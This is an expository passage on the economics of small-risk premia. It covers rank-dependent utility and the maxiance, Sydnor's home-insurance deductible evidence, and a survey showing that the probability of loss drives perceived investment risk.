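A quadratic weighting function shows why the maxiance matters. Let h(p) = p + θ(p − p²), with θ between 0 and 1, and let u be a straight line. Since F² is the distribution function of the better of two independent draws, the value of a risk is exactly its mean less θ times its maxiance. With θ = ½, a person would pay 25 dollars to avoid a fair toss for 100 dollars, the same as the kinked person with c = 1. The two people value every zero-mean risk with two outcomes equally, so we cannot distinguish them by their choices between such risks and sure amounts. But to avoid a risk that loses 100 dollars one time in four, gains 100 one time in four and otherwise changes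 nothing, the kinked person would pay 12.50 dollars and the other would pay 18.75.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven's general formula covers curved utility and curved weighting together. Suppose that a person would have a middle outcome with probability q, and that a zero-mean risk replaces this outcome, while better and worse outcomes elsewhere stay as they are. If the risk has variance σ² and maxiance M when it occurs, the premium is approximately

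π ≈ ½Aσ² + ½B·qM, where B = −h″(p)/h′(p)

Here p is the probability of an outcome worse than the middle one, plus half of q. The person pays π only when the middle outcome occurs. B measures the curvature of the weighting function, as A measures the curvature of utility. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, explain that a small risk has small payoffs under expected utility and a small probability under the dual theory, and their formula needs both the payoffs and the probability to be small.

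For the person with logarithmic utility, wealth of 100,000 dollars and θ = ½, B is 1 at p = ½. The table shows the two parts of the premium for a fair coin toss for 100 dollars.

| Probability that the toss occurs | Utility term | Weighting term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The weighting term dominates as the stakes shrink, and the utility term dominates as the probability shrinks. This result conflicts with expected utility because the preference is no longer linear in probabilities, but it is consistent with second-order stochastic dominance, since a rank-dependent person dislikes every mean-preserving spread if both u and h are concave. The formula also allows an h that overweights both extremes, as many experiments suggest. B is then negative at some levels of p, where the weighting term makes the person more willing to take small risks.

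### Home-insurance deductibles

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, avoided the problem of hypothetical bets by studying the deductibles that home insurance customers chose. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer bears. Most customers chose a low deductible, although it cost them significantly more than the expected value of the extra cover. When he fitted a standard model to these choices, the implied relative risk aversion was in the hundreds, which he considered implausibly large.

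Suppose a household pays 100 dollars a year to lower its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500, and makes a claim one year in twenty. The extra cover pays 25 dollars a year on average. With exponential utility, the purchase makes sense only if absolute risk aversion A is at least about 0.002, which is a relative risk aversion of about 200 for a household with 100,000 dollars of wealth. Such a household would also refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing 350 dollars or gaining any sum, however large.

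The kink at zero does not by itself explain this purchase. The premium and the deductible are both losses, and v is a straight line for losses, so a person whose v has only this kink would pay just 25 dollars for the cover. For probability weighting alone to explain the purchase, the household would have to treat the one-in-twenty chance as one in five. The weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992 gives that chance a weight of only 0.11, which makes the cover worth 56 dollars. If the household also regards the premium as ordinary spending and counts each dollar of an uninsured loss as 2.25, their estimate of loss aversion, the cover is worth 125 dollars. Sydnor's finding is therefore strong evidence against utility of final wealth with a plausible A, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

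The expansion implies that people should insure large losses before small ones, because the cost of a risk grows at least with the square of its size. Yet many homeowners are underinsured against total losses, which, together with the low deductibles, is the reverse of this pattern. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* examines the causes of underinsurance. Homeowners may be underinsured because they misjudge the cost of rebuilding rather than because they are willing to bear the risk, so underinsurance is less direct evidence about preferences than the low deductibles are.

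### What people call risky

The premium formula describes what people would pay, which need not match what they mean by "risk". In *What Drives Risk Perception?*, Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 other people in nine countries. Each respondent saw nine histograms of annual returns in random order and rated from 1 to 7 how risky each investment was and how likely they would be to invest. All the histograms had a mean of 6%, but they differed in standard deviation (16% or 32%), skewness (−1, 0 or 1) and kurtosis (3 or 10.8). The researchers paid no performance bonus because the questions had no right answer.

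The table shows how average ratings changed when one feature of the distribution differed from a symmetric baseline with a standard deviation of 16% and a kurtosis of 3. Skewness refers to returns, so a positive value means a long tail of gains.

| Change | Perceived risk, professionals | Perceived risk, others | Willingness to invest, professionals | Willingness to invest, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
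| Standard deviation 32% | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Skewness −1 | −0.26 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Skewness 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Kurtosis 10.8 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Doubling the standard deviation had no significant effect on perceived risk in either group, although it quadruples the variance. It did make people less willing to invest, as the expansion predicts, but the sizes of the effects don't match the predictions. For an investor with exponential utility and a risk aversion of 3 who puts all their wealth into the asset, the doubling raises the variance term from 3.8% to 15.4% of wealth. Raising the skewness from 0 to 1 should make the asset more attractive, by 0.6% of wealth at the lower standard deviation. Respondents disliked the higher skewness about as much as the doubled standard deviation.

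The chance of a loss accounts for this pattern, because with the mean fixed, a long tail of gains leaves more of the ordinary outcomes below zero. Holzmeister and colleagues compared nine combined measures of risk, including semi-variance, maximum loss and the value of each distribution under prospect theory. The probability of loss did best, explaining 84.8% of the variation in average perceived risk among professionals and 78.7% among other respondents. For willingness to invest, the figures were 98.0% and 96.5%. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal return with a mean of 6% raises the chance of a loss only from 35% to 43%, which may be why respondents hardly reacted to the change.

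These percentages describe averages for nine distributions, and individual ratings varied far more. The comparison of measures was exploratory, and the probability of loss did not vary independently of skewness. People judged the distributions from histograms, where the share of bars below zero is easier to see than the variance. But professionals, who learn to measure risk by volatility, gave almost the same answers as everyone else.

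The probability of loss cannot replace variance as a measure of what small risks cost. A fair coin toss has a one-half chance of loss whether the stake is 1 dollar or 1,000, but anyone who prefers more money to less would pay at most 1 dollar to avoid the 1-dollar toss.
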